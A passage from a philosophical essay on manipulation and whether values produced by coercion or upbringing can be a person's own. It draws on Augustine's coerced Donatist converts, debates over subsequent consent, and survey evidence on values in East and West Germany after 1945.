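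Robert Noggle looks instead at what the manipulator is trying to produce. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant attempt of its kind to clarify the concept. Noggle has since argued more broadly that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's own better judgment, as when a tired parent gives in to nagging.

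The two definitions differ on guilt trips. Suppose a mother doesn't want her grown son to take a job in another city. She tells him at every family dinner that a good son would stay, though she privately thinks there is nothing wrong with leaving. He knows what she is doing, but the guilt wears him down and he turns down the job. On the hidden-influence account, this isn't manipulation, because she hid nothing that mattered. On Noggle's account it is, because she wanted him to feel guilt that she thought he didn't deserve.

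Noggle's verdict is the more natural one here, but it depends on the mother's insincerity. If she believed that leaving would be a betrayal, then on his original account she would only be trying to make her son feel what he ought to feel. The same might be true of the dean. If he sincerely thought that Ann had the best life available and that Beth was wasting hers, he could claim to be correcting a mistake. Most people would still want to discount Beth's new values. So to judge whether a later generation's values came from manipulation, we need to know not only whether the people who spread them were sincere, but also whether anyone subjected to their influence could have seen what was happening and objected.

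### Children have no earlier values to bypass

These definitions work badly for small children. A two-year-old notices hardly any of the influences on her, so almost all child-rearing would count as hidden. On Noggle's original account, by contrast, parents who sincerely despise foreigners could teach their children to despise them too without manipulating them.

Mele's condition does not apply either, because it protects long-standing values for which a person is responsible, and small children have no such values. He considers a nice little boy called Mickey, who is only just becoming responsible for what he does. Overnight, manipulators give Mickey the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned to adjust his behaviour in response to its consequences, so he had some control over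 his old values, even if not enough to make him responsible for them.

Michael McKenna replies, about a similar pair of children, that "it is just dumb luck what values they start with". Cyr builds on this point to argue against Mele that, unless nobody is ever responsible for anything, children must at some stage become responsible for actions that come from values they got by luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between these children and manipulated adults, and concludes that Beth can be responsible too.

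That may be right about responsibility. But the dean destroyed Beth's considered way of life, whereas parents who teach a baby to share her toys destroy nothing of the kind. Mele's verdict on Mickey is plausible because Mickey, too, already had an outlook to lose. A newborn has no earlier outlook that anyone could respect or bypass, so a test that depends on one cannot tell good upbringings from bad ones.

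Some upbringings are still better than others. Adults are bound to influence children, but they are answerable for how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about doctors and cafeteria managers, who often can't present a choice without steering people one way or another. It compares them to a man on a crowded subway train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

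### Schooling, indoctrination and an open future

Suppose the town from the first section has two schools that teach children to value privacy. At one school, teachers explain why the founders cared about it, make pupils argue the other side, and keep library books that attack it. At the other, teachers punish questions, say that only thieves and perverts criticise privacy, and keep the children away from anyone who does. When they leave, pupils from both schools may value privacy equally firmly, like Ann and Beth.

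Every school teaches values without relying on reasons to some extent. Teachers stop children from hitting each other long before the children can follow an argument against it. So a lack of reasons isn't enough to make the strict school's teaching indoctrination, and the difference must lie partly in what the pupils will be able to do later.

Joel Feinberg developed this thought in his work on a child's right to an open future. He held that children have rights that adults must protect until the children are old enough to exercise them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives his example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her future right to walk even if she is too young to walk now. Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He thought an impartial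 court would aim to send children into adult life "with as many opportunities as possible".

That aim is impossible if taken literally. A girl who practises the violin every afternoon will not become a champion swimmer, and one who hears every objection to her parents' faith can't grow up with her grandmother's untroubled belief. The same problem with counting options came up in the comparison of a world that had lost a songbird and gained a vaccine. A more sensible aim would be a reasonable range of lives, including some her parents would not choose.

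Whether a pupil's future is open depends on her state of mind as well as her circumstances, because opportunities are of little use to her if she has learned not to consider them. A pupil from the strict school might have good grades, money and a legal right to live anywhere, but if she is convinced that everyone outside her circle is depraved, she will probably never find out whether another life would suit her.

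### Habermas on arguing with one's parents

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, approached the problem by considering parents who choose their children's genes. Defenders of this practice say it is like hiring tutors or sending a child to a training camp. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, Habermas replies that upbringing works through communication. Parents have reasons for what they expect, and they address the child as someone who will eventually be able to answer. An adolescent can look back at how she came to have certain values, decide that her parents were wrong and break away.

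She cannot do that with a genetic design, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". He does not assume that genes fix a person's fate. If parents design a daughter to be musical and she comes to love music, she need not feel that anything is wrong. He is concerned about a daughter who resents the plan, because she can interpret her parents' intention but can't undo it. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but she can never trade places with the people who designed her.

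Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of the book that includes this essay, objects that socialization also begins at birth and is imposed on an infant who understands none of it. Some of its effects, such as a terror of hell acquired at age four, are very hard to reverse. The designed musician, by contrast, can quarrel with her parents about what they did and refuse to play. She can't get rid of her talent, but neither can someone born with it by chance.

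So Habermas seems to have drawn his line in the wrong place. Some upbringings leave a person unable to question a value, and some genetic changes, such as one that improved her memory, might make questioning easier. But his point about reasons still holds. If a girl's parents tell her that privacy protects people from blackmail, she can investigate and may find they were wrong. If a gene makes her flinch at exposure, she has no claim to check. The strict school in the town is more like the gene than the parents.

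### Whether the power to revise can replace consent

The dean could have asked Beth for her consent, and she would have refused, so leaving her able to change back would not excuse him. Nobody can ask a baby which values she would like to grow up with, so requiring consent would mean condemning every upbringing.

Habermas suggests a partial substitute for consent. Someone who treats an embryo to prevent a terrible disease may presume that the future person would agree, because nearly everyone would want to avoid it. We can extend this to teaching a child to speak, read and stay out of traffic, but not to making her a concert pianist or a believer in privacy, since many reasonable people want to be neither. For these more contested aims, the best available substitute is the power to revise them.

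The mere ability to revise one's values is not enough, though. Suppose the brainwashers had given Beth a switch that would restore her old values. She would never use it, because they had also erased every value that might have led her to do so. Mele's condition handles this case by disregarding any ability to act otherwise that depends only on what the manipulators implanted.

Children are in a similar position, because they can revise a value only by using other values, which they also got from somebody. A girl whose parents taught her both obedience and honesty may one day find that honesty requires her to disobey. If her upbringing had been perfectly consistent, she might have had nothing to revise her values with. To be really able to revise them, she therefore needs some contact with people who live differently and some practice in arguing. She should also be able to change her mind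 without losing her home.

We also shouldn't require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments. Christman does not require this, and thinks it would be unrealistic for some people. A father who could not stop loving his children has not been brainwashed. Mele mentions Martin Luther's remark that he could not do otherwise than protest, and we wouldn't discount Luther's convictions merely because he had become unable to abandon them. We should ask whether a person had a fair chance to question a commitment before it became so firm, and whether she can still understand an objection to it.

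If she did have the chance to revise the value, that chance can partly substitute for consent. It helps make the value her own, because she kept it when she could have given it up. But consent also gives other people permission to act, and a later chance to revise can't do that. For example, a teacher who beat his pupils wronged them even if they all grew up to be independent thinkers.

The founders of the town can't get their great-grandchildren's permission to teach them that privacy matters, but they can teach it with reasons and keep the opposing arguments available in the library. If the great-grandchildren then give privacy up, the founders have no grounds to complain about the process. If nobody in three generations has changed their mind, an observer should find out what happens to people who try. Hearing that the pupils are grateful for their education would not be enough, since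 pupils of the strict school might be the most grateful.

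## Augustine's converts, who came to approve of their own coercion

In the early fifth century Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, knew adults who had left their church under threat of punishment and then thanked the people who had threatened them. Their thanks look like better evidence that coercion can do people good than the thanks of pupils at a strict school, who may never have known any other kind of teaching.

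Augustine's converts had been Donatists, members of a Christian movement that broke with the rest of the church in about 311 because it rejected a new bishop of Carthage. In 405 the emperor Honorius ordered them to reunite with the Catholics. According to *Freedom by Coercion*, a study of the limits Augustine set on state force, the penalties were fines, loss of property, exile and flogging, but not death. Some Donatist bands had attacked Catholics, and a government could justify stopping them to prevent harm to others, but peaceful Donatists also came under pressure.

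Vincentius, the leader of a tiny group that had split from the main body of Donatists, wrote to Augustine that nobody should be compelled to follow righteousness. Augustine replied in *Letter 93* (408) that he used to think so too. He had wanted the church to fight only with arguments, because he thought force would fill it with people pretending to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind by naming towns, beginning with his own, that had converted out of fear and were now sincerely Catholic.

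Historians disagree about which town Augustine meant. If it was Thagaste, his birthplace, the mass conversion probably happened about sixty years before the letter, so many of the keen Catholics he saw there had never been coerced. But the people he quotes describe their own change of mind.

### Fear to break the habit, teaching to persuade

Augustine's defence of the penalties runs roughly as follows:

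1. Many Donatists had never weighed the case for their church. They stayed in it out of habit or laziness, because of false rumours about Catholics, or because they feared violent members of their own side.
2. Teaching alone had little effect on them, because custom had hardened them.
3. The threat of fines and exile broke the habit and made them look into the question.
4. What they then read and heard persuaded them, so they now hold the Catholic faith willingly.
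5. They are grateful, and they say the bishops had a duty to trouble them.
6. The penalties were therefore an act of love, like tying down a man who is delirious with fever and about to run to his death.

The fourth step matters a great deal to Augustine. He concedes that if the authorities had frightened the Donatists without teaching them, this might look like "a kind of inexcusable tyranny". In another letter, which *Freedom by Coercion* quotes, he calls forcing people without teaching them "more burdensome than beneficial". He also denies that anyone can be good against their will. In his view, fear only gets people to examine a truth they had been happy to ignore.

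Besides this account of the process, Augustine makes a much simpler claim about content, that we should consider whether the thing people are coerced into is good or bad. Pharaoh oppressed the Israelites out of love of power, he says, while Moses punished them severely out of love for them. If whether coercion is justified depends only on the cause and the motive, the converts' gratitude makes no difference. Augustine evidently thinks it does, since he says that their example changed his mind.

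The converts describe different histories. Some say they already agreed with the Catholics but were afraid of other Donatists. The emperor's threat merely cancelled out the threat from their neighbours, and their approval is good evidence because they held the belief before anyone coerced them into acting on it. Protecting them from their neighbours might have worked as well, without fines. Others had heard false stories about what Catholics offered on the altar, and when they went in they learned the truth, which they could pass on and other people could check.

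The hardest cases are the converts who say they had no wish to inquire until they were in danger of losing something. They did inquire, but the law punished anyone who inquired and remained a Donatist. A law that fined everybody who had not listened to both sides would have made people think without favoring either answer.

Augustine also quotes only people who were pleased. He compares those who held out to patients with an incurable disease, and says that doctors shouldn't give up medicine on their account. Anyone who had joined insincerely could hardly admit it to a bishop who supported the penalties, so Augustine never really answers his own earlier worry about pretended Catholics. His best evidence of sincerity is his report in a later letter that converts were working to bring in other Donatists, which went beyond obedience. This isn't conclusive either, since people under suspicion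 have a reason to look zealous.

### Bayle, Locke and Proast

French Catholics used Augustine's letters in the 1680s to defend Louis XIV's campaign against Protestants. The king had quartered soldiers in their homes until many converted, and in 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected them. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher who had moved to Rotterdam, replied in his *Philosophical Commentary* (1686) by attacking the use of "compel them to come in", a line from a parable in Luke's Gospel, to justify forced conversion. Augustine had quoted the same line to Vincentius.

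Bayle's central point was that every persecutor could use the same argument. Each church believes it is the true one. If the true church may compel people to join, each church will conclude that it may do so, and Christians will have no principled complaint when others compel them. Bayle imagined an emperor of China who asks newly arrived missionaries what they would do with people who refused to convert. If the missionaries answered honestly that they would use force once they had the power, the emperor would be right to expel them.

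Augustine could answer that people can abuse any good rule, and that it is right to punish murderers even though courts sometimes hang the innocent. But an accused man and his judge usually agree about what murder is and what would prove it, whereas Catholics and Donatists disagreed about what was supposed to justify the force. Bayle's argument therefore succeeds against Augustine's claim about content, at least as a rule for people who might be mistaken. Grateful converts don't settle the dispute either, because another church that combined fines with sermons would probably win some too. The Donatists had already used imperial edicts against groups that broke away from them, including Vincentius's, as Augustine reminded him.

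John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that force cannot produce belief. People can't believe something just because they decide to, so a fine may get a man into church but can't convince him of what he hears there. This was a good reply to anyone who thought punishment persuaded people directly, but Augustine had never claimed that. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, made Augustine's point against Locke in 1690, arguing that force could help "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider reasons they would otherwise ignore.

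Proast was right about the psychology, so Locke had to look for other objections. One of the best was that Proast's penalties fell on people for dissenting, whether or not they had considered the reasons. A dissenter who had studied the question for ten years would be punished, while a member of the national church who had never thought about it would not. Locke also argued that most of the world's rulers belonged to religions Proast considered false, so a general permission to use force would drive more people away from the truth than towards it.

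Proast's success is a problem for anyone who relies on the converts' sincerity. If force could never lead to sincere belief, then a sincere convert must have been persuaded by something else, such as a good argument. But force can affect which books people read, which preachers they hear and what they suffer if they remain unconvinced. The resulting belief can be sincere, so its sincerity does not show that good arguments produced it.

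### Rawls's exchanged believers

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) imagines two people in full possession of their reason and will who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Some psychological process would convert each to the other's view, though both object to going through it. Rawls supposes that in time both would "accept conscientiously their new beliefs", which means they would hold them as seriously as anyone holds a faith, rather than merely being content afterwards. He says we still may not put them through the process.

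Suppose Felix is a Donatist and Marcus is a Catholic, and the process gives each man the other's beliefs. Augustine could point to Felix as a grateful convert, and a Donatist bishop could point to Marcus. If their later acceptance justified the process, it would justify both conversions. It would also justify changing both men back a year later, since they would come to accept that too. Because the argument supports all these changes equally, it gives no reason to make any of them.

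The converts' acceptance is also no evidence about which church is right. The same process would have given Catholics the same conviction about the rival church, so an observer who hears Felix praise Catholicism learns only that he has been through the process.

The symmetry does not prove that the two conversions are equally good. Augustine would say that Felix gained his salvation and Marcus lost his. But then Augustine's argument depends on Catholicism being true, which brings back Bayle's objection, and Felix's approval adds nothing to the argument.

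The example also doesn't discredit everyone who changes their mind under pressure, because Rawls stipulates that the process works equally well in both directions. Suppose instead that two astronomers disagree about whether Jupiter has moons, and someone forces them both to look through a telescope. Only the one who denied it will change his mind. We might object to the force, but his new opinion is worth having, because looking through the telescope would not have converted his rival. So it is reasonable to ask whether the same methods, used to promote the opposite view, would have made any grateful convert just as grateful. The Donatists who discovered that the rumours about the altar were false do fairly well on this test. Those who began to study only because they feared ruin do worse, since a Donatist emperor might have frightened lazy Catholics into studying Donatist books.

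Rawls adds two conditions for interfering with people for their own good. Their reason or will must be evidently failing or absent. The interference must also respect principles of justice and follow the person's settled aims or, if nobody knows these, aim at things people want whatever else they want. He derives these limits from a thought experiment in which people choose rules for their society without knowing their own beliefs. They would accept some protection against their own irrationality but would not let others attack their convictions on the promise of making them agree later. He says the same limits apply to education.

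Augustine compared the Donatists to people who were delirious or half asleep, so he did claim that their reason was failing. But a peaceful Donatist who ran a farm and argued capably about Scripture showed no sign of delirium other than his Donatist beliefs. If the disputed belief itself counts as proof of illness, Rawls's requirement that the failure of reason be evident doesn't rule out coercing anyone.

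### Consent that comes afterwards

Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to justify interference by a person's later consent, which they call *subsequent consent*. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), suggested this justification for parents who restrict a child for the child's own good. Such parents, he wrote, are wagering that the child will one day see that they were right. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. He meant it as a limit on parents' power, since parents would have less right to impose a rule if they couldn't expect the child ever to see its point.

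For adults, Dworkin relied on other kinds of consent. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knew the Sirens' song would enchant him. That instruction entitled them to keep him tied up. The Donatists had given no such instruction. Dworkin also asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He thought they would be most likely to accept those that preserved or improved their ability to make and carry out their own decisions. By that standard, they would be unlikely to accept exile for belonging to the wrong church.

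Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) turned Dworkin's suggestion into a general theory, which based the justification for interference on actual consent. In a passage reproduced in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), Carter counts people as consenting afterwards if they say they consent, or if they would be disposed to say so when asked or when given some relevant information. For example, a stranger dragged off an unsafe bridge counts as consenting if they would consent on learning that it was about to collapse.

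*A justification of paternalism* (Carter, 1974) rules out consent that someone gains by "warping" the other person's preferences, and one of its cases adapts Rawls's example of brainwashing. This exception is clearly right, but how it applies depends almost entirely on what counts as warping. Augustine would say that fear had straightened out preferences that custom had already warped, while Vincentius would say that fear had warped them.

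The theory drew other objections. Van De Veer argued that if people have a right against interference until they give it up, it is "surpassingly mysterious" how consent on Thursday could remove a right that they still had on Monday. He also pointed out that whether an act was permissible would depend on luck, since the person might be struck by lightning before consenting. Tziporah Kasachkoff observed that an owner's later approval does not turn a theft into a loan. She also asked what we should say if a person is grateful for a while, regrets the interference after another change of values, and perhaps changes again.

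Later consent does not seem to be necessary either. In Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten considers someone who condemns us for pulling him off the unsafe bridge. Once he has objected, it would be wrong to stop him again, but we were still justified the first time if we had no way of knowing that he would object.

### Chwang on gratitude and not minding

Chwang (2009) replies in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that most of these problems also arise for consent given in advance. People change their minds before an operation as well as after it, and a surgeon may be deceived about whether a patient has agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what it was reasonable to expect, we should judge someone who acts expecting later consent the same way, even if a lightning strike prevents that consent. If we judge by what actually happened, luck affects both kinds of consent.

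The most useful part of Chwang's defence is the distinction between consent and gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You may be glad that the bag is in the river and still demand that he pay for it. In one of Van De Veer's examples, a gang knocks a man out and so keeps him off a plane that later explodes. He can be grateful to be alive without consenting to what they did. Chwang thinks consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can do that without being pleased. When a student cited one of Chwang's drafts and only then asked permission, Chwang had no wish for him to cite it, but did not mind.

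This distinction rules out many cases of people who benefited from being wronged. A convert might thank God for his new faith and still want the emperor to return his fine. But some of Augustine's evidence still counts, because he reports that some converts said the bishops had a duty to trouble them. That comes close to consent in Chwang's sense, since people who believe others had a duty to punish them are unlikely to ask for compensation.

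It still matters how the converts reached this opinion. Chwang accepts that a mad scientist can't acquire permission by brainwashing his victims to consent later, and proposes giving more weight to the opinion they held before the brainwashing. This works if the victims had a considered opinion beforehand. It is harder to apply to the Donatists. If Augustine is right about them, they were in no good state to consent either before the law, when they were ignorant and lazy, or after it, when they were informed but frightened.

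Chwang admits that the proposal, like Mele's condition, doesn't work for small children. We have to say instead that some ways of causing consent are legitimate and others are not. Chwang, like Mele, objects to bypassing a person's judgment. Holding a man back from a bridge doesn't do that, because he can still decide what he thinks of being held back. Chwang leaves it to other theorists to sort the remaining legitimate causes from the illegitimate ones, and fairly points out that they must do this for prior consent too. But for anyone judging values by their origin, this sorting is the main problem. We can't use later consent to show that a process was acceptable if we must know the process was acceptable before we can trust the consent.

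Chwang also considers a man who forces himself on women because he expects them to consent afterwards, and replies that sex requires special rules, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time. That seems right, but sex is probably not the only such case. Many people care at least as much about controlling their religious convictions, and some Christians have died for them. If refusals carry special weight in religion too, subsequent consent could justify grabbing a man on a bridge but not fining a Donatist.

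### What the converts' approval can show

The man on the bridge judges his rescuer by a wish to live that he had before the rescue. Beth, the professor in the previous section, could judge her brainwashing only by priorities that the brainwashers had left or put in her mind. Augustine's converts fall between them. They had always wanted to be saved and accepted the Bible, so they could judge their new church partly by standards they had before they were coerced. Their approval therefore counts for more than Beth's, even though fear influenced how they applied those standards.

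The converts' approval matters to how others should treat them now. A Donatist emperor who forced them back into their old church would be coercing people who sincerely disagreed with him, and the fact that an earlier emperor had done the same would not excuse him. But the converts can forgive only what was done to them, not the fines and exile imposed on neighbours who never converted.

The converts' disapproval would be more informative than their approval. Fear and teaching both pushed them towards thanking the bishops, so a convert who kept the new faith but still condemned the penalties would be doing so despite that pressure. If nearly all the converts did this, we would have strong evidence that the penalties were wrong by the converts' own standards. Their thanks are weaker evidence that the penalties were right, because the penalties were partly designed to produce people who would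 think so.

The authorities could have gotten better evidence by lifting the penalties, letting Donatists preach freely and asking the converts again after some years. By then the converts would have heard the other side and could have said they disapproved without fear. But in 408 Augustine was arguing for keeping the penalties.

The same test would help in the town from the first section. Suppose the police fine anyone who locks a drawer or draws the curtains, and send round a teacher to explain the benefits of openness. Twenty years later most residents thank them. If the residents would have been just as grateful to police who fined people for leaving the curtains open and sent round a teacher to praise privacy, their thanks are no evidence of which policy is better. But suppose the council abolishes the fines, residents hear from critics of openness, and ten years later they still leave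 their drawers unlocked. The founders would then have some reason to take the residents' opinion of privacy seriously, though still no reason to think the police had been entitled to fine anyone.

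## Two Germanies and the values that descendants inherit from coercion

The grandchildren of Augustine's converts grew up Catholic without anyone threatening them. They had never belonged to another church or been fined for it, so they couldn't judge the penalties by comparing life before and after. Germany after 1945 is a similar but better-documented case. The Allies divided a population that had lived under Nazi rule for twelve years, and two sets of authorities then tried to give it new values. Many people born decades later hold those values sincerely, though nobody forced them to.

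### How the two programmes worked

As Voigtländer and Voth recount in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), the occupying powers ran or licensed every newspaper, rewrote school curricula and locked up hundreds of thousands of people involved with the Nazi regime. Millions of Germans had to fill in detailed questionnaires. In the American zone, the authorities made many people visit former concentration camps or watch films about the Holocaust. They wanted to stamp out racial hatred, militarism and authoritarian attitudes.

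In the West, the harshest measures ended quickly. By 1948, more than 80 per cent of the civil servants whom the American military government had dismissed were back at work. The Federal Republic, founded in the western zones in 1949, gave amnesties to most former party members. Its citizens could leave, and about half a million people moved from West to East before 1961, according to *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020). The new state guaranteed freedom of worship but was not neutral about religion, since it let the main churches levy a tax and teach religion in state schools.

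The Soviet authorities also removed Nazis from office, but they cared more about establishing communist control. The German Democratic Republic (GDR), founded in their zone in 1949, treated the churches as ideological enemies. In *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020) describe how officials obstructed church activities, ridiculed believers, and threatened Christians' careers and their children's education. Religious instruction gradually disappeared from state schools. Socialist ideology pervaded the lessons, and children attended afternoon activities run by official youth organisations.

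In 1954 the ruling party introduced the *Jugendweihe*, a coming-of-age ceremony in which fourteen-year-olds pledged allegiance to the state and the party. It took place at the same age and time of year as Protestant confirmation. Taking part was voluntary in theory, but children who refused faced public ridicule and often could not go on to higher education. By 1960, 99 per cent of the age group took part.

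At first East Germans could still leave through Berlin, and about a fifth of the population had left by 1961, when the government built the Wall. Only slightly more than 600,000 got out between then and the end of 1988, according to *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006).

### Anti-Semitism before and after re-education

From its surveys in 1946, the American military government estimated that nearly 40 per cent of Germans were anti-Semites, and German surveys in the early 1950s still put the figure at about a third. Support for denazification among Germans in the American zone fell from 57 per cent in 1946 to 17 per cent by 1949. In Wolfratshausen, a rural district in Bavaria where a fifth of the inhabitants had belonged to the Nazi Party, the head of the district and his associate stamped every denazification questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known".

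These figures suggest that a few years of films and questionnaires changed few minds about Jews. They are weaker evidence of attitudes to democracy, because people could want free elections and still resent denazification. Many thought it unfair that the Americans punished minor offenders quickly and left the most important cases until last. Germans answering questions from an occupying army may also have been careful about what they admitted.

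Voigtländer and Voth looked for longer-term effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they strongly agreed that Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution and exploit their history for gain. The share was 6.7 per cent in the former American zone, 7.6 per cent in the French, 3.9 per cent in the British and 3.0 per cent in the Soviet. They argue that the shares differ because the British and Soviet authorities concentrated on high-ranking Nazis, while the Americans investigated so many people that they caused resentment.

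That is plausible, and the gap between the British and American zones remained in a comparison limited to towns near their shared border. But the zones were not assigned at random. The American zone included Bavaria, which differed from the north in many ways besides who occupied it. The sample also contained few towns from the French zone, and people in the Soviet zone had lived through forty more years of dictatorship.

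The same surveys also show how long the previous regime's teaching lasted. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compares birth cohorts among 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. About 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. The increase was largest in places where anti-Semitic parties had done well before the First World War.

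Differences in the number of radios, cinema seats and party members per head did not explain where the prejudice was strongest, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute it to the schools and youth organisations. They infer this by elimination because every town had Nazi schools, which left them unable to compare pupils with and without that schooling. People born in the 1930s also went through bombing and defeat as children, and a comparison of birth years can't fully separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of the lessons.

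Some of the hatred seems to have outlived the pupils' own generation. Towns with especially many committed anti-Semites among people born in the 1930s also had more prejudice among people born after 1945, and even among those born after 1975. This remained true after the economists allowed for how the towns had voted before 1914. Parents and neighbours may have passed the prejudice on, though some other feature of these towns could have influenced older and younger residents alike.

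### East Germans on the state and on God

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a survey in which the same German households are interviewed every year. The 1997 and 2002 interviews included questions about who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. The researchers compared people who had lived in the East before reunification with West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. In 1997 the East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to say that providing this security was wholly or mostly the state's job.

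The gap was widest among people who had spent longest under communism. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2 to 7 points. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this rate the gap would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. That was too optimistic, because when the panel repeated the questions in 2017, the gap was closing more slowly.

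Schools and propaganda do not explain the whole gap. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about a quarter of it to the East's dependence on transfers from richer regions, which gave people there a practical reason to favour state support. The two populations also differed before Germany was divided. Becker and colleagues note that in the election of December 1924 the Communist Party won 5 per cent in the future West and almost twice that in the future East. Many of those who later fled the East probably disliked communism more than those who stayed. But neither difference easily explains why the same individuals changed their minds after 1997, so living under the regime very likely had some effect of its own.

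The change in religion was much larger. The share of East Germans with no religion rose from 7.6 per cent in 1950 to 69.3 per cent in 1990, while in West Germany it rose from 3.7 per cent to between 11 and 12 per cent. The share of East German newborns who were baptised fell from 85.8 per cent in 1950 to 28.3 per cent in 1970. In a 1992 survey of Protestants and people without a religion, 31.6 per cent of East Germans born between 1941 and 1950 said they had never had a religion, compared with about 77 per cent of those born in the 1960s.

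The East was already less devout before the GDR existed. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Protestant churches there recorded about 39 attendances at communion a year for every hundred members, against 55 in the West. Religious people may also have been more likely to flee the GDR. But Stolz and colleagues calculated that even if every emigrant between 1949 and 1961 had been religious, this would have raised the share of people without a religion by only 1.7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 17.6. So although the comparison is imperfect, the effect is too large to be due only to these differences.

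When the pressure stopped, few people returned to the churches. Baptisms rose slightly and then fell back. Pickel and Pickel (2024) report in *Religiosity, non-denominationalism, and their political consequences in East and West Germany* that the religious differences between East and West remained largely intact. The news site Worldcrunch described a survey in which more than 71 per cent of eastern Germans under 28 said they had never believed in God, almost the same share as among people aged 38 to 47. In *Towards a Society of Stable Nones*, Müller and Porada expect East Germans who grew up without a tie to religion to become a majority soon.

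### If the taint passes down

Jana and Lukas are two hypothetical Germans born in 1995. Jana, from Leipzig, has never believed in God. Her grandmother stopped taking her children to church in 1958 so that they could go to university. Lukas, from Munich, believes in free elections and a free press. The Americans dismissed his grandfather, a teacher and Nazi Party member. He got his job back two years later and taught the new curriculum because he was afraid of being dismissed again. Nobody has ever pressured Jana or Lukas, and both are sincere.

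One could argue that both values are still tainted, because each would probably not exist without the coercion. David Enoch's view that injustice in a preference's history makes it less autonomous supports this argument. If the values were not tainted, a government could make its methods respectable by frightening one generation into silence and then pointing to the sincerity of the next. This would have worked very well in East Germany, since parents who had stopped practising a religion had little to pass on to their children.

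But if any coercion in a value's past permanently counts against it, hardly any value will pass. Jana's ancestors were probably Lutherans, and they were so because a sixteenth-century duke had decided that his subjects would be. If coercion taints her unbelief, it also tainted their faith, so she has no untainted alternative to return to. Lukas has the same problem, because his family's political values came from Nazi schools before the Americans arrived.

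It is also unclear how much of Jana's unbelief is due to the GDR. Stolz and colleagues tested a model, developed by the sociologist David Voas, in which every Western and Central European country becomes secular over about two centuries. The model fitted West Germany well but not East Germany, because the state there had sped up secularization. If the model is roughly right about the long run, Jana or her children might have been unbelievers even without the GDR.

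### Waldron's waterholes

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can make an arrangement just even though it began as a wrong. He imagined groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust because the intruders already have plenty of water. Then a drought dries up all the waterholes except that one. Justice now requires the owners to share it, so the intruders have a right to use it and driving them out would be wrong, even though they were wrong to force their way in.

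Waldron wrote about land and resources, particularly land that settlers took from indigenous peoples. One could argue similarly that an imposed value can come to deserve deference once people are free to give it up, have heard the case against it, and still keep it. Time alone would not be enough, just as the intruders gain no right to the waterhole just by drinking from it for fifty years.

Lukas's values do well by this standard. West Germans have long been able to read attacks on their political system, vote governments out and move abroad. After the student protests of 1968, the public grew more concerned about the former Nazis who still held high office. People who criticised the republic for employing these officials were applying democratic standards to their own government, which fear of the occupiers could not have made them do.

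People in the East have lived with alternatives to the values promoted there only since 1989. Religious unbelief has lasted, but some people's faith in the state weakened after they had lived under another system. They may have reconsidered that faith and found it unjustified, or they may have been adapting to a new majority, as their parents had adapted to the old one.

It is less clear that unbelief has faced much scrutiny. In Plough's *Why We're Still Atheists*, a writer born in the GDR in 1985 recalls a teenage exchange trip to Israel meant to build empathy with Jewish and Muslim students. None of the East Germans could take part in a conversation about religion. The writer says that for most people in the region, becoming religious would take a conscious intellectual effort. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that legal freedom of religion may not be enough to make any religion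 a serious option. If Jana has never heard a believer explain what faith is for, her unbelief has lasted without being tested.

The Germans born in the 1930s show why survival alone is a poor test of a value. They spent fifty years in a society that taught the truth about the Holocaust and made public anti-Semitism taboo, yet a tenth of them were still committed anti-Semites. If only length of survival counted, their hatred would have a better claim than Jana's unbelief. So Waldron's argument applies to values only if scrutiny means that people have understood the objections and have some answer to them. Lukas could probably meet this condition, and Jana could after some reading and a few long conversations. The anti-Semites couldn't, because their view rested on false claims about Jewish power and guilt.

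### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

A different reply is that none of this history matters. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Evolution is still true even if a party official in Leipzig taught it to children to embarrass the local pastor. Whether God exists doesn't depend on what the GDR did to churchgoers, and democracy isn't a worse system because an army introduced it.

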